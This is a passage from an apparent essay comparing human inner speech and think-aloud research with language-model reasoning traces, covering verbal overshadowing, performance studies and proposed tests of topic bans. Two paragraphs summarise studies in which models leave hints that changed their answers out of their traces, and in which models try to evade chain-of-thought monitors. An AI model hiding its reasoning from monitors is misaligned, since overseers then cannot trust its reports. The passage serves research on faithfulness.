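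The main reply is that language can be useful for reasoning without being necessary. Most people can add up a short bill in their heads but make fewer mistakes on paper. Alderson-Day and Fernyhough draw a similar distinction in describing Vygotsky's approach, which concerns how people use language to improve abilities they could have without it. Patients who lost their language as adults had also spent decades learning with its help, so their abilities don't show how well someone who never had language could reason.

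The experiments that block inner speech are compatible with both positions. Adults who can't talk to themselves lose a useful reminder and some of their memory for words, but they can still do many tasks. We therefore can't infer from the human evidence how much a model should need its trace in general, because that depends on the task and on what the model can compute without writing anything down.

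### Thinking aloud and explaining

Thinking aloud is closer to a reasoning trace than inner speech is, because others can read a transcript of it. Anders Ericsson and Herbert Simon, who did much to establish thinking aloud as a research method, argued that its effects depend on what the experimenter asks for. Someone multiplying 24 by 36 may already be saying "six fours are twenty-four" silently, so saying it aloud adds very little. Describing a mental image takes longer, because the person has to find words for it, but it should not change the order of their thoughts. Explaining why they chose one method over another can change what they do next, because they may have to come up with a reason they didn't have in mind.

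Fox, Ericsson and Best tested this distinction in a 2011 meta-analysis of 94 studies with nearly 3,500 participants. Thinking aloud had almost no effect on performance compared with working in silence (a correlation of −0.03, indistinguishable from zero). Asking people to describe or explain what they were doing improved their performance. Both tended to slow people down.

Wurgaft, Zhang and colleagues (2025), in *Scaling up the think-aloud method*, ran a much larger experiment than usual for this field. They asked 640 people to think aloud while playing the Game of 24, in which players combine four numbers with basic arithmetic to make 24. Another 60 people played without being asked to speak. On the same problems, those thinking aloud solved 49% and the others 53%, a difference that was not quite statistically significant (p = 0.067). Thinking aloud also added about seven seconds to an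 average time of nearly two minutes.

A small drop in accuracy could just mean that talking gets in the way. If thinking aloud changed how people reasoned, it should also change which problems they found hard, so Wurgaft and colleagues compared success rates problem by problem. The correlation was 0.83 between two random halves of the think-aloud group and 0.79 between the think-aloud and control groups. The difference was not significant, so the same problems seem to have been hard in both conditions. This doesn't prove that people used the same steps, since two methods can fail on the same problems.

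The recordings were also incomplete. Software prompted participants to speak whenever they had been too quiet for 20 seconds, yet the researchers still discarded about a fifth of the trials because the transcripts contained nothing relevant to the puzzle. Many of those participants were presumably still working on it, so a gap in a spoken account of someone's thinking may mean only that the person stopped talking.

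Many instructions about a model's reasoning, such as "justify every step" or "reason like a sceptical lawyer", are more like requests for explanation than requests to think aloud, because they call for material that might not otherwise have appeared. If models respond as people do, such instructions may change the thinking as well as its wording. The change could help, as it did on average in the meta-analysis, or do harm, as in verbal overshadowing.

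### How far the answer depends on the trace

With people, we can at least imagine the thinking going on unchanged while they report it. A model's trace can't be a separate report of that kind, because each token becomes part of the input for the next. In the notation used earlier, with c for the prompt, t for a trace and a for an answer:

p(a | c) = Σ p(t | c) × p(a | c, t)

The sum runs over every trace the model might write. The first term is the probability of a particular trace, and the second is the probability of the answer given that trace. An instruction about style changes the first term by making some traces more likely than others. It can also affect the second term directly, because the instruction is part of c. If the second term were the same for every trace, the trace would have no influence on the answer.

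The trace also lasts much longer than silent speech, which fades in seconds. A model can use any token in its trace thousands of tokens later, as long as the text still fits in its input, so in this respect the trace is more like notes on paper. A person can also say one thing silently while saying another aloud. Hurlburt and colleagues describe a nursing student who was explaining to a colleague how to draw blood while silently saying a differently worded sentence to herself. A language model normally produces a single sequence of words, although its activations can carry information that those words don't express, as the experiment with "aquariums" showed.

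Because the prompt also appears in the second term, the answer can depend on part of the prompt that the trace never mentions. Chen, Benton and colleagues tested for this in *Reasoning Models Don't Always Say What They Think* (2025). They gave models multiple-choice questions with and without a hint, such as a note that a Stanford professor favoured a particular answer, and looked at cases where adding the hint switched the model to the hinted answer. Claude 3.7 Sonnet mentioned the hint in only 25% of these cases, and DeepSeek-R1 in 39%. Traces that left out the hint were longer on average than those that mentioned it, so brevity doesn't explain the omissions. Both models date from early 2025, and the exact percentages may not hold for current ones.

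A model can easily use a hint like this without writing out its reasoning. In *When Chain of Thought is Necessary, Language Models Struggle to Evade Monitors* (2025), Emmons, Jenner and colleagues made the task harder, so that models needed several steps of reasoning to act on the hidden information. The models then tended to write those steps in the trace, where a reader could find them. Emmons and colleagues distinguish traces that justify an answer the model could have reached anyway from traces that carry out computation the model needs. The second kind is much harder to fake or leave out, but it can still omit other influences on the answer.

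Researchers can also test the second term by changing the trace. In *Thought Anchors* (2025), Bogdan, Macar and colleagues repeatedly restarted a model's reasoning at a chosen sentence and let it write something different from there. Some sentences influenced the final answer far more than others, and those that set out a plan or reconsidered earlier work tended to matter most. This is good evidence that the answer depends on what the trace contains, at least for the mathematics problems they used.

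Removing a model's reasoning trace doesn't necessarily stop it from reasoning in words. In *Reasoning Models Can Be Effective Without Thinking* (2025), Ma, He and colleagues filled in a short dummy trace and had the model go straight to its response. With a limit of 700 tokens on one set of competition mathematics problems, this raised accuracy from 28.9% to 51.3%. But the model could still write out its working in the response, after the marker that ends the trace. A closer counterpart to blocking a person's inner speech would be to forbid written steps anywhere in the output.

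### The objection to calling it thinking

Subbarao Kambhampati, a computer scientist at Arizona State University, and his colleagues object to terms such as "thoughts" and "reasoning traces". In *Stop Anthropomorphizing Intermediate Tokens as Reasoning/Thinking Traces!* (2025), they argue that these terms give people unjustified confidence in a model's answers and lead researchers to ask the wrong questions. Training often rewards a model for a correct final answer without checking whether the steps before it are valid. The model may therefore produce text that reads like careful reasoning because such text tends to precede correct answers.

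Their strongest evidence comes from a related paper, *Beyond Semantics* (2025), by Stechly, Valmeekam and colleagues, including Kambhampati. They trained small models to find paths through mazes. Each training example included a record of the steps taken by a standard search algorithm, which software could check for errors. Even models trained on correct records sometimes gave a valid path after an invalid series of steps. The researchers then trained other models on examples that paired each maze with the record from a different maze. These models did about as well as the ones trained on correct records, and better on some unfamiliar kinds of maze. The extra tokens evidently didn't need to describe a correct search to help.

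This is a serious problem for anyone who takes a fluent trace as proof of sound reasoning, but it is weaker evidence that the contents of traces don't matter in general. The maze models learned a narrow task from scratch in a formal notation, while large language models are first trained on enormous amounts of human writing, in which the meaning of one sentence constrains the next. Bogdan and colleagues found that changing a sentence in a language model's trace can change the answer. A trace can also affect an answer without being a valid argument for it, just as a mistake in someone's working can influence their final answer.

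People's accounts of their own thinking are unreliable too. In a 1977 study, Nisbett and Wilson asked shoppers to choose the best of four identical pairs of stockings. The shoppers strongly favoured the pair on the far right, but none of them gave its position as a reason. This doesn't show that the shoppers weren't thinking, so omissions and invented reasons in a reasoning trace aren't enough to show that a model isn't thinking either.

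Kambhampati and colleagues could fairly answer that we have other reasons to believe that shoppers think, and that calling a trace "thinking" assumes that models do too. Experiments can measure whether an instruction changes the words in the trace, the activations or the answer without settling that dispute or assuming that a change in one of these implies a change in the others.

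## When does putting thoughts into words make performance worse?

Describing a face can make people worse at recognising it. In the largest replication of this finding, writing a description lowered accuracy by 4 or 16 percentage points, depending on when people wrote it. Language models tested in 2024 also became less accurate on several tasks, including one involving faces, when they reasoned in writing before answering. Results for newer models are more mixed, with some losses on tasks where the human research gives no reason to expect them.

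### The bank robbery

In *Verbal overshadowing of visual memories*, Schooler and Engstler-Schooler (1990) showed people a short video of a bank robbery. Half later spent five minutes writing a description of the robber, while the rest listed US states and their capitals. Everyone then tried to pick the robber out of a line-up of eight photographs. In the first experiment, about 64% of those who had listed capitals chose correctly, compared with 38% of those who had described the robber.

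The finding was surprising, because rehearsing something normally helps people remember it. It also mattered to the police, who routinely ask witnesses for descriptions. But several laboratories failed to reproduce the finding, and a 2001 meta-analysis found a much smaller average effect than the original study did.

*Registered replication report* (Alogna, Attaya and colleagues, 2014) pooled results from 31 laboratories that had registered their plans in advance and used the original video and line-up. A mistake in the protocol made the project more informative. In the first of the 1990 experiments, people did an unrelated task for 20 minutes before writing their descriptions, but the new protocol put the description first and a 20-minute crossword second. One laboratory noticed before anyone had analysed the data, and 22 of the laboratories then repeated the experiment in the intended order.

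| Order of events after the video | Laboratories | Effect of describing the robber on correct identifications (95% confidence interval) |
|---|---|---|
| Description, crossword, line-up | 31 | −4.0 points (−7.2 to −0.9) |
| Crossword, description, line-up | 22 | −16.3 points (−20.5 to −12.1) |

All 22 laboratories that used the later description found that it made performance worse. With the early description, no single laboratory's result differed reliably from zero, and the effect appeared only when the researchers combined the laboratories' results.

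Changing the order changed two delays at once. People who did the crossword first had 20 minutes to forget the robber before describing him, and then saw the line-up immediately. The larger drop in accuracy could come from describing a faded memory or from having the description fresh in mind at the line-up. Alogna and colleagues point out that the police would need to know which explanation is right. Witnesses rarely describe a suspect straight after a crime, so most may be at risk if the problem is faded memories. Few would be at risk if the problem is fresh descriptions, because witnesses rarely see a line-up straight after giving a description.

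A model answers immediately after its reasoning trace, much as the line-up followed the later description. However, the model still has the original picture or text in its input, whereas a witness has only a memory of the robber. Harm that depends on forgetting should therefore not carry over to models, but harm that depends on having just put something into words might.

### Why a description might do harm

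Chin and Schooler (2008), in *Why do words hurt?*, compare three explanations. One is that people rely on their own description instead of what they saw. A witness who writes "long nose" just to fill the page may later pass over a robber with an ordinary nose. A study of wine tasting supports this explanation. Describing a wine made untrained wine drinkers worse at recognizing it afterwards, but didn't harm the performance of trained tasters or people who didn't drink wine. Untrained drinkers can probably taste more than they can express, so their descriptions are a poor record of the taste.

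The wording of the request matters too. In one experiment, 240 students looked at a photograph of a face, and most of them then described it. Some had to fill in 25 lines even if they felt they were guessing, and they did worse at identifying the face than students who had described nothing. Others, told to report only details they were confident of, did better than the students who had described nothing.

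Poor descriptions can't fully explain why describing a face makes people worse at recognising it. Many studies find no correlation between how accurate people's descriptions are and how well they later recognise the face. Describing one face can also impair recognition of faces the person never described, and describing a car can impair memory for a face.

Those results suggest a more general shift in how people process what they see. We normally recognise a face as a whole, but describing it directs attention to separate features, and people may still be focusing on features at the line-up. Macrae and Lewis produced a similar effect without asking people to describe a face. After the robbery video, they showed people large letters made of smaller ones. People who read out the small letters did worse at the line-up than a control group, and people who read out the large ones did better. However,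 Chin and Schooler acknowledge that very little research has measured the supposed shift directly.

A general shift could also explain some results on problem solving. Schooler, Ohlsson and Brooks (1993) found that thinking aloud made people worse at insight problems but not at problems they could work through analytically. Insight problems require people to see the question in a new way. For example, people might have to work out how to throw a ball so that it stops and comes back without touching anything. The answer is to throw it straight up.

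Later work casts doubt on whether the harm depends on a problem requiring insight. Gilhooly, Fioratou and Henretty (2010) had 80 people solve problems either silently or while thinking aloud. Thinking aloud hurt performance more on spatial problems than on verbal ones, but no more on insight problems than on others. The meta-analysis by Fox, Ericsson and Best found almost no average effect of thinking aloud. Talking may interfere mainly when the material is hard to put into words.

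The remaining explanation is that people who have struggled to describe a face become more cautious and say that the robber isn't in the line-up. In the 1990 experiments and the 2014 replications, he was always in the line-up, so saying this was always a mistake. Among people in the replications who made a mistake, those who had described the robber were more likely than the others to say he was absent rather than pick the wrong person.

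To separate caution from poor memory, Wilson, Seale-Carlisle and Mickes, in *The Effects of Verbal Descriptions on Performance in Lineups and Showups*, repeated the experiments with some line-ups that did not include the robber. They modelled each face as having a certain strength in the witness's memory:

strength of an innocent face ~ N(0, 1)

strength of the robber's face ~ N(d′, 1)

Here N(m, 1) is a bell curve with an average of m and a standard deviation of 1. The witness picks the most familiar face if its strength exceeds a threshold, c, and otherwise picks nobody. Correct identifications fall if memory is poor, which means a smaller d′, or if the witness is cautious, which means a higher c. But when the robber is absent, only a higher c reduces mistaken identifications, because d′ doesn't affect the strength of innocent faces.

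Wilson and colleagues found no sign of poorer memory in people who described the robber immediately. These people identified him in 52% of the line-ups that included him, against 49% for the control group, and their estimated rate of picking an innocent suspect was slightly lower (9% against 11%). People who described him after 20 minutes were worse at telling him apart from innocent people, so greater caution about picking anyone cannot explain the whole effect.

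In a further experiment, descriptions written after the delay contained fewer details that could single out the robber, relative to generic details that would fit many faces. This supports the first explanation, at least for why timing matters, since people write poorer descriptions once their memories have faded. Chin and Schooler expect different explanations to apply in different situations.

### The 2024 test on language models

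Liu, Geng and colleagues (2024), in *Mind Your Step (by Step)*, used this kind of research to predict when written reasoning would harm a model's performance. They identified six types of task on which verbal thinking can make people perform worse, and adapted a representative experiment for each. They predicted that models would also perform worse on three of the tasks, because they thought the limitation behind the human result would apply to models too. They considered harm less likely on the other three, where they thought the limitation would not apply.

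Each model usually received the same problems with two prompts, one asking for a direct answer and the other for step-by-step reasoning before the answer. The table shows the results for GPT-4o, a 2024 OpenAI model that took all six tests.

| Task | Predicted a loss? | Direct answer | Reasoning first |
|---|---|---|---|
| Decide whether a string of letters fits a hidden grammar | Yes | 87.5% correct | 64.4% correct |
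| Find another picture of the same face | Yes | 64.0% correct | 51.2% correct |
| Learn the labels of ten vehicles | Yes | 2.9 attempts | 12.5 attempts |
| Recognise contradictory statements | No | 53.2% correct | 93.9% correct |
| Match the water levels in two cups | No | 38% correct | 40% correct |
| Choose the best of four apartments | No | 80% correct | 87% correct |

The figures for contradictions come from the largest of three sets of statements, and those for apartments come from choices where one apartment was clearly the best.

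In the grammar task, each model was given 15 strings that followed the same hidden rules and then judged whether a new string followed them too. The researchers had changed a letter in half of the new strings so that they broke the rules. People can often tell which strings fit without being able to say why, and some studies find that looking for rules they can state makes them worse at the task. Of the eight models tested with and without a prompt to reason, seven did worse when they reasoned, although three of the Llama models lost only about two points. The eighth, Claude 3.5 Sonnet, did slightly better, but the difference was not significant.

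The paper's headline figure for this task, a drop of 36.3 points, compares two different models. On the same sample of problems, OpenAI's o1-preview, an early reasoning model, scored 57.7%, and GPT-4o without reasoning scored 94.0%. Those models may differ in other ways, so the 23.1-point drop when GPT-4o used reasoning is better evidence of reasoning's effect.

The face task came closest to verbal overshadowing. Models had to match a face to one of five candidates who shared the same race, gender, age group, eye colour and hair, so describing those attributes would not have helped. All six models scored lower when they reasoned. Claude 3 Opus fell from 44.0% to 29.6%, while Claude 3.5 Sonnet fell only from 97.8% to 94.8%. Two open models scored below the 20% expected from guessing, with or without reasoning, so their small losses are weak evidence that reasoning hurt them.

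The models may have done worse because they relied on a poor description, or because reasoning in words made them compare separate features instead of whole faces. Caution is an unlikely explanation, since the right face was always among the five candidates. The models also had the pictures in their input, so the task didn't test memory.

The vehicle task gives a better idea of what went wrong. One feature of each vehicle predicted its label 80% of the time, and each vehicle also had a unique colour. The models went through the list of ten vehicles repeatedly, with feedback after each guess, until they had labelled them all correctly or completed 15 passes. Without reasoning, GPT-4o usually had a perfect score by the second or third pass. With reasoning, it got stuck at about eight out of ten, the score it would get by following the 80% rule and ignoring the exceptions, even though its input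 contained the correct label for every vehicle it had already seen. Liu and colleagues concluded that reasoning probably led the model to favour a general rule over the answers it already had. People who explain their observations make a similar mistake, although in the original experiment they explained after the feedback and not before the guess.

The other three tasks involved different limitations. People get worse at recognising a contradiction after trying to explain how both statements could be true. Most models were close to chance on this task when they answered directly, so reasoning could not lower their scores much, and it greatly improved some of them. But Gemini 1.5 Pro, the best model without reasoning, fell from 73.2% to 68.2% on the largest set when it reasoned. On the cup task, people do better by imagining the cups tilting than by reasoning in words. Models have no experience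 of tilting cups, and reasoning made no significant difference to their poor scores.

In the apartment study, people who deliberated chose worse than people who had been busy with something else, probably because there were too many features to remember. A model can look up every feature in its input. When one apartment was clearly the best, reasoning raised Claude 3.5 Sonnet's score from 81% to 95%. Llama 3.1 70B did much worse after reasoning, largely because it often failed to give an answer.

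The results fit the predictions well, but the predictions left a lot of room for judgement. It isn't always obvious whether a human limitation applies to a model, and once a task has failed to show a loss, it would be easy to decide that the limitation doesn't apply. Liu and colleagues tried many variations of the last three tasks and accept that other versions might have produced losses. In their 2024 abstract, they wrote that reasoning maintained or improved performance on these tasks. In the abstract of the version published in 2025, they call the effects mixed, which is a fairer summary.

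Human psychology still seems useful for predicting where written reasoning might hurt performance. In a conference poster, Liu and colleagues compared their 50 results with 378 earlier comparisons of models with and without written reasoning. Written reasoning lowered performance significantly more often on their own tasks, and by larger amounts.

### Newer models with reasoning switched on and off

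The models in that study are now old, and most reasoned only when prompted. Some newer reasoning models have a setting that turns reasoning off, so researchers can compare the same model with and without reasoning. But most newer studies use different tasks, so they test the broader idea without repeating the 2024 experiments.

*SyntaxBench* (Larni, Nahed and colleagues, 2026) tested open models on simple tasks involving letters. Alibaba's Qwen3.6-27B was 95.2% accurate at recognising palindromes with reasoning off and 88.6% with it on. Reasoning made almost no difference to Google's Gemma4-31B on the easiest tasks.

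Verbal overshadowing doesn't predict the loss on palindromes, because the rule is easy to state and the obvious way to apply it is to check the letters one pair at a time. A simpler explanation is that writing out the letters gave Qwen more chances to make a mistake.

Written reasoning might help models count letters. A model processes text as tokens, so it doesn't receive a word's letters separately. With reasoning off, accuracy fell from 97.7% for English words of one token to 46.2% for words of six or more. With reasoning on, it fell only from 100% to 75%. Not all the models could run in both modes, so differences between the models may explain some of that gap.

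A setting's name can also be misleading. Larni and colleagues ran DeepSeek-R1 in a "non-thinking" configuration, which stopped the software from recording the reasoning separately but did not stop the model from reasoning. Comparing the model's two modes therefore provides little evidence about the value of written reasoning.

Results on other tasks are also mixed. *BrainBench* (2026) reports that extended thinking helped with questions about what a speaker meant, where the literal reading was often wrong. But it hurt on some trick questions and questions about everyday physics, apparently because the model abandoned a correct first answer. *Evaluating the Inductive Abilities of Large Language Models* (Jin, Zhang and colleagues, 2025) also reports that written reasoning sometimes hurts when a model has to infer a rule from examples, which is closer to the grammar task.

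Apsel and Jones (2026), in *Inference-Time Reasoning Selectively Reduces Implicit Social Bias in Large Language Models*, used the 2024 results to make a new prediction. On one view, people's implicit biases come from the same kind of learning as their feel for an artificial grammar, because they absorb, without trying, which words and groups tend to go together. Written reasoning made models worse at artificial grammars. If it did so by disrupting their use of such patterns, it should also make them less biased.

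They tested this by giving models a list of words about careers and families and asking them to pair each word with a name such as Ben or Julia. They scored the results as follows:

score = (share of career words paired with a man's name) + (share of family words paired with a woman's name) − 1

A model that always follows the stereotype scores 1, and one that pairs words and names at random scores about 0. The researchers used the same method for 15 stereotypes about race, gender, religion and health, with 50 runs for each.

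With reasoning on, Claude Opus 4.1's average score fell from 0.589 to 0.181. This means it followed the stereotype for about 59% of words, down from about 79%, where 50% would mean no bias. The score for OpenAI's models fell from 0.413 to 0.130, but this compares GPT-4.1 without reasoning to a separate reasoning model, o3. Gemini 2.5 Flash and Llama 3.3 70B showed no significant change.

Apsel and Jones then tested the proposed mechanism using words with no social stereotype. For example, people rate "cause" as neutral, but it tends to appear in text alongside bad things such as damage and illness, while "restore" tends to appear alongside good ones. Reasoning did not weaken these associations, as it should have if it weakened learned associations in general.

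The prediction about bias was therefore right for some models, but probably for the wrong reason. More likely, reasoning gives a model more opportunity to recognise a stereotype that its safety training taught it to avoid. Consistent with this, reasoning had its largest effects on well-known stereotypes linking race to guilt and gender to careers, and almost no effect on stereotypes about skin tone and weight, where the test used words such as "dark" and "thin" that also have ordinary meanings. Apsel and Jones suggest that differences in safety training may help explain why some models changed and others did not.

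### More, less or different reasoning

Asking a model to reason for longer often helps up to a point and then starts to do harm. *Towards a Mechanistic Understanding of Large Reasoning Models* (2026), a survey, describes the usual relationship between length and accuracy as an inverted U. One explanation, which *The Deterministic Horizon* (2026) attributes to Wu and colleagues, is that each extra step is another chance to make an error. Suppose that a model gets each step wrong with probability e and never corrects itself. The chance that all n steps are right is then:

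P(no errors) = (1 − e)ⁿ

If each step has a 1% chance of error, the chance of getting every step right is about 82% for 20 steps but only 37% for 100. But too few steps can leave part of the problem unsolved, so an intermediate length is best. According to the same work by Wu and colleagues, the best length gets shorter as models become more capable. Real models sometimes catch their own errors, so this calculation exaggerates how much a long trace reduces accuracy. *The Deterministic Horizon* attributes the decline more to models' limited capacity for attention.

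This explanation could apply even when the material is easy to put into words. It could account for the palindrome result, and perhaps for part of the performance loss on grammars, without appealing to human psychology. The vehicle result is harder to explain this way, because GPT-4o's errors seem to have come from following a rule too consistently rather than from random slips.

Correlations can overstate the harm from long traces. Models tend to write more about hard problems and also get more of them wrong, so long traces would go with wrong answers even if length did no harm. Experiments that change the length are more convincing. *To Think or Not To Think, That is The Question* (2026) tested models on questions about what other people know or believe, and found that limiting reasoning tokens reduced the problems that came with long deliberation.

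A longer trace may also fail to help a response recover from a bad start. *Legibility is Not Interpretability* (2026) estimated a model's chance of success from each point in its response. Turning on the model's thinking mode raised the share of responses that looked promising throughout from 24% to 61%, but the share that started badly and recovered did not rise comparably.

None of this supports a general instruction to reason less. Such an instruction would have improved GPT-4o's performance on the face task but made it much worse on the contradictions. It also may not work, since some models keep reasoning even when told to answer directly, according to the survey. Anyone comparing performance with and without reasoning therefore needs to check what the model wrote.

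Changing the kind of reasoning may work better than changing the amount. In *To Think or Not To Think*, models answering multiple-choice questions often started from the options and tried to justify one. Making them work out an answer before matching it to the options reduced this problem. Instructions also affected how well the students who described a face did, and those who had to keep writing after they had run out of details they were sure of did worst. An instruction such as "give at least ten reasons" could put a model in a similar position.

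## What does the psychology predict for a model told to avoid a topic?

The human research suggests seven predictions about a model told to avoid a topic, but only some of them test ironic process theory. Others could come true through priming, in which mentioning a word makes it more likely to appear again. The instruction "Do not mention the Eiffel Tower" contains the tower's name, so a model with nothing like Wegner's monitoring process might still bring up the tower more often than if the user had said nothing about it.

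### Naming and forbidding

Suppose a researcher asks a model to plan a day in Paris and collects 100 reasoning traces for each of three versions of the prompt. The tower appears in 20 traces when the prompt never mentions it, 50 when the prompt mentions it neutrally, and 30 when the prompt forbids it. (These figures, like all the later ones about Paris, are invented.)

Compared with saying nothing about the tower, the ban seems to backfire, since 30 is more than 20. Compared with a neutral mention it works, since 30 is less than 50. Both comparisons are correct, and they fit together:

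effect of the whole instruction (+10) = effect of naming the tower (+30) + effect of forbidding it (−20)

For someone who just wants fewer towers, the relevant figure is the +10, which compares forbidding the tower with leaving it out of the prompt. Testing ironic process theory requires the −20, the difference between forbidding the tower and naming it. According to the theory, trying to avoid a thought is what brings it to mind, so forbidding the tower should produce more mentions than naming it does. The ban would have to push the count above 50 to match that prediction.

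Neither of the main studies of models has quite this control. Mann and colleagues' neutral condition omits the instruction not to mention the word, and that instruction is the only part of their template that names it, so their control resembles the prompt that never mentions the tower. Ramnauth and Scassellati recognise that the strongest form of the white bear effect requires a comparison with a prompt that mentions the bear, but the one they use is a request: "Include white bear in the description". A ban could produce more mentions than a neutral prompt and still produce far fewer than a request.

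A better control might say "You may mention the Eiffel Tower or leave it out", which is about as long as the ban and names the tower in the same place. Even this isn't perfectly neutral, because a model might take it as a hint that the user is interested in the tower. The researcher should therefore try several wordings. If a ban looks effective against one control and harmful against another, we have learned more about the controls than about the ban. Ramnauth and Scassellati also include a useful extra condition that forbids something unrelated, such as flowers, to check whether banning anything changes the output.

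The researcher also has to decide what counts as a mention. If most of the 30 traces name the tower only to repeat the instruction, the model may still be following the ban in its plans, so the researcher needs to count these mentions separately.

### The seven predictions

In the table, "ban" means a prohibition and "neutral" means a neutral-mention control.

| Prediction | Measure and comparison | Result that would refute it | Does priming alone predict it? |
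|---|---|---|---|
| 1. A forbidden topic appears more than a neutrally mentioned one | Share of traces with the topic, ban minus neutral | The difference is zero or negative | No |
| 2. The gap grows under load | The same difference, with and without a second task | The difference does not rise | No |
| 3. The topic returns more strongly once the ban is lifted | Share of later traces with the topic, after a ban and after a neutral mention | The topic is no more common after a ban | No |
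| 4. Replacement instructions work better than prohibitions | Compliance rate under each | Prohibitions do as well or better | Yes, if the replacement doesn't name the topic |
| 5. Strongly associated topics are hardest to avoid | Violations of bans on topics closely and loosely linked to the task | Violations are equally common for both | Yes |
| 6. Avoiding a topic costs accuracy | Correct answers on the main task, ban and neutral | Any loss is smaller than a margin set in advance | No |
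| 7. Practice improves avoidance | Violations on the first and tenth tasks, with and without a ban | Violations do not fall, or fall just as much without a ban | No, repeated bans should make it worse |

Ironic process theory predicts extra mentions of the topic under a ban, an effect of load, a rebound after the ban is lifted, and a loss of accuracy. Testing these predictions can produce evidence for or against the theory, although any theory in which avoidance takes effort would also predict the loss of accuracy. Priming could explain why replacement instructions work better than bans and why closely associated topics are harder to avoid, so confirming those two predictions in their simple form wouldn't favour the theory. The prediction that practice helps comes from a different line of human research.

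The theory predicts that suppression will backfire and produce extra mentions of the topic mainly under load, so a negative result without load wouldn't refute the theory. The choice of measure also matters, since Wegner observed that indirect measures detect suppressed thoughts more readily than people's own reports do. Researchers should decide in advance which measure will settle the question, because anyone free to pick between traces, probabilities and probe scores afterwards can nearly always find one that agrees with the theory.

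The prediction about **load** is the most distinctive, but a rise in the forbidden count relative to the neutral one is not enough to confirm the theory. Suppose that under load the forbidden tower appears in 48 traces instead of 30, while the neutral count stays at 50. The difference rises from −20 to −2, as predicted. But the same thing would happen if the words "do not" stopped affecting the model's output, because a ban without its negation is just a mention. It would take something like Wegner's monitoring process to push the forbidden count past 50.

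It is also unclear what should count as load for a model. Experimenters have had people memorise numbers, answer under time pressure or, in one study that Wang and colleagues include, tolerate pain. Mann and colleagues insert up to 1,024 tokens of other text between the ban and the point where they measure the word's probability. The added text also moves the ban further from that point, which could weaken the ban even if nothing competes for the model's attention. A cleaner test would use two prompts of equal length and give the model a second task in only one of them, such as keeping a running total of ticket prices while it plans.

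The human evidence on replacement comes partly from research on "if-then" plans for changing behaviour. Gollwitzer (2015), in *Setting One's Mind on Action*, gives the example of a teacher who wants to stay friendly towards a demanding student. The teacher could plan to respond in a friendly manner, to ignore the request, or not to get upset. Gollwitzer cites *Planning what not to eat* (2011) as research suggesting that the last kind, a plan not to do something, is the least effective. That paper predicted that such plans would strengthen the habit people wanted to break, and its results were in line with the prediction. *Setting free the bears* (2011) also lists focused distraction, the method of the red Volkswagen experiment, among the promising ways to deal with an unwanted thought.

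"Spend the day along the canals" doesn't name the tower, so a fairer comparison with the ban would be "visit the canals instead of the Eiffel Tower". If that still works better than the ban, priming can't be the whole explanation, and having something else to write about probably helps. The theory would attribute this to the operating process being given a distraction and not having to search for one.

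A model is more likely to break a ban on a topic it would often mention anyway. If its ordinary plans for Paris include the tower 20% of the time and the sewer museum 1% of the time, we should expect more violations for the tower whether or not Wegner's theory is right. It would be better evidence for the theory if the difference between a ban and a neutral mention were larger for closely associated topics, especially under load. The human precedent is the word-association experiment in *The Hyperaccessibility of Suppressed Thoughts*.

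**Accuracy.** The forbidden topic must be irrelevant to the main task, such as white bears in a geometry test. Banning the word "triangle" could lower the model's score just by taking away a word it needs. The test also has to be large. Miller (2024), in *Adding Error Bars to Evals*, calculates that under reasonable assumptions a test needs about 969 questions to have an 80% chance of detecting a three-point difference in scores, so a 50-question test that finds no loss does little to refute the prediction.

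Studies of people conflict on whether practice helps. *Suppressing Unwanted Memories Reduces Their Unintended Influences* describes a think/no-think experiment by Levy and Anderson in which unwanted memories intruded for 60% of items on the first attempt to suppress them, and much less often as people kept trying. Practice at negating a rule seems less useful. In *How Not to Fall for the White Bear*, Wirth, Kunde and Pfister (2019) describe an earlier experiment in which people swiped left or right on an iPad according to a rule, or did the opposite when told to negate it. When they negated the rule, their fingers veered towards the side it originally required, and did so just as much if they had also negated it on the previous trial. Repetition did help people who had learned the opposite response as a separate rule. In their 2019 experiments, Wirth and colleagues found that a recent negation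 could make negating easier, particularly when negations were frequent or had been frequent earlier.

A model could practise avoiding a topic by doing ten tasks in one conversation under the same ban. Its weights wouldn't change, but by the tenth task, the nine earlier plans without the tower would give it a pattern to copy. The control conversation should therefore contain nine similar plans and no ban.

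### After the ban is lifted

To look for a rebound, the researcher continues each Paris conversation with the same new request: "Now plan a day there for my parents. Include anything you like."

| First prompt | Traces with the tower, first plan | Traces with the tower, second plan |
|---|---|---|
| Never mentions the tower | 20 | 20 |
| Mentions it neutrally | 50 | 45 |
| Forbids it | 30 | 40 |

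Mentions rise from 30 during the ban to 40 after it, but this is not a rebound, because 45 traces mention the topic after a neutral mention. Ending a ban that works should bring back some mentions even if the ban has no after-effect. Only a figure clearly above 45 would support the theory.

Even 60 would have an ordinary explanation, since the second plan might reasonably include the most famous sight in Paris if the first left it out. The researcher could rule this out by adding a group whose first prompt asks for a day along the canals, so that the plan omits the tower without a ban. The earlier exchange must also stay in the model's input, because a fresh conversation would contain no ban to rebound from.

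Since rebound replicates poorly in people, as Niczyporuk concludes, a model that showed none would disagree with the theory but not necessarily with people.

### How many prompts and samples

Suppose first that each set of 100 traces came from 100 different prompts, with a separate set of prompts for each condition. The apparent backfire of 10 points would have a 95% confidence interval from −2 to 22, so it could easily be due to chance. The effect of forbidding, −20 points, would have an interval from −33 to −7, so it is fairly convincing.

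It would be much less convincing if all the traces came from a few prompts. A request for a day out with children might lead to the tower almost every time, and a request for jazz clubs almost never. Running the jazz prompt 100 times measures its own rate precisely but reveals very little about other prompts. Traces from one prompt share whatever is peculiar to its wording, so they are not independent evidence about bans in general. Statisticians call the mistake of treating them as independent pseudoreplication. *GYROval* (2026), a study of cultural values in language models, gives the standard formula for how much it matters:

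design effect = 1 + ρ(m − 1)

Here m is the number of traces per prompt, and ρ measures how alike traces from the same prompt are. It is 0 if they are no more alike than traces from different prompts and 1 if they all give the same result. With ten prompts, ten traces from each and a ρ of 0.3, the design effect is 3.7. The 100 traces then carry about as much information as 27 independent ones, and the interval for the effect of forbidding widens to between −46 and 6. Real evaluations have the same problem. On DROP, a reading test with many questions about each passage, Miller found that accounting for the shared passages roughly tripled the margin of error.

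Using the same prompts in every condition helps, because the researcher can then compare the jazz request with a ban to the jazz request without one. For comparisons of this kind, Miller gives a formula for the number of prompts, n, needed for an 80% chance of detecting a real difference, with a 5% risk of a false alarm:

n = (1.96 + 0.84)² × (ω² + σ₁²/K + σ₂²/K) / δ²

In this formula, δ is the smallest difference worth detecting and K is the number of traces per prompt in each condition. The effect of the ban has variance ω² across prompts, and traces from the same prompt have variance σ₁² in one condition and σ₂² in the other. For Paris, suppose ω² is 0.07, both σ² values are 0.16, and the researcher wants to detect a difference of 10 points.

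| Traces per prompt | Prompts needed | Traces in each condition |
|---|---|---|
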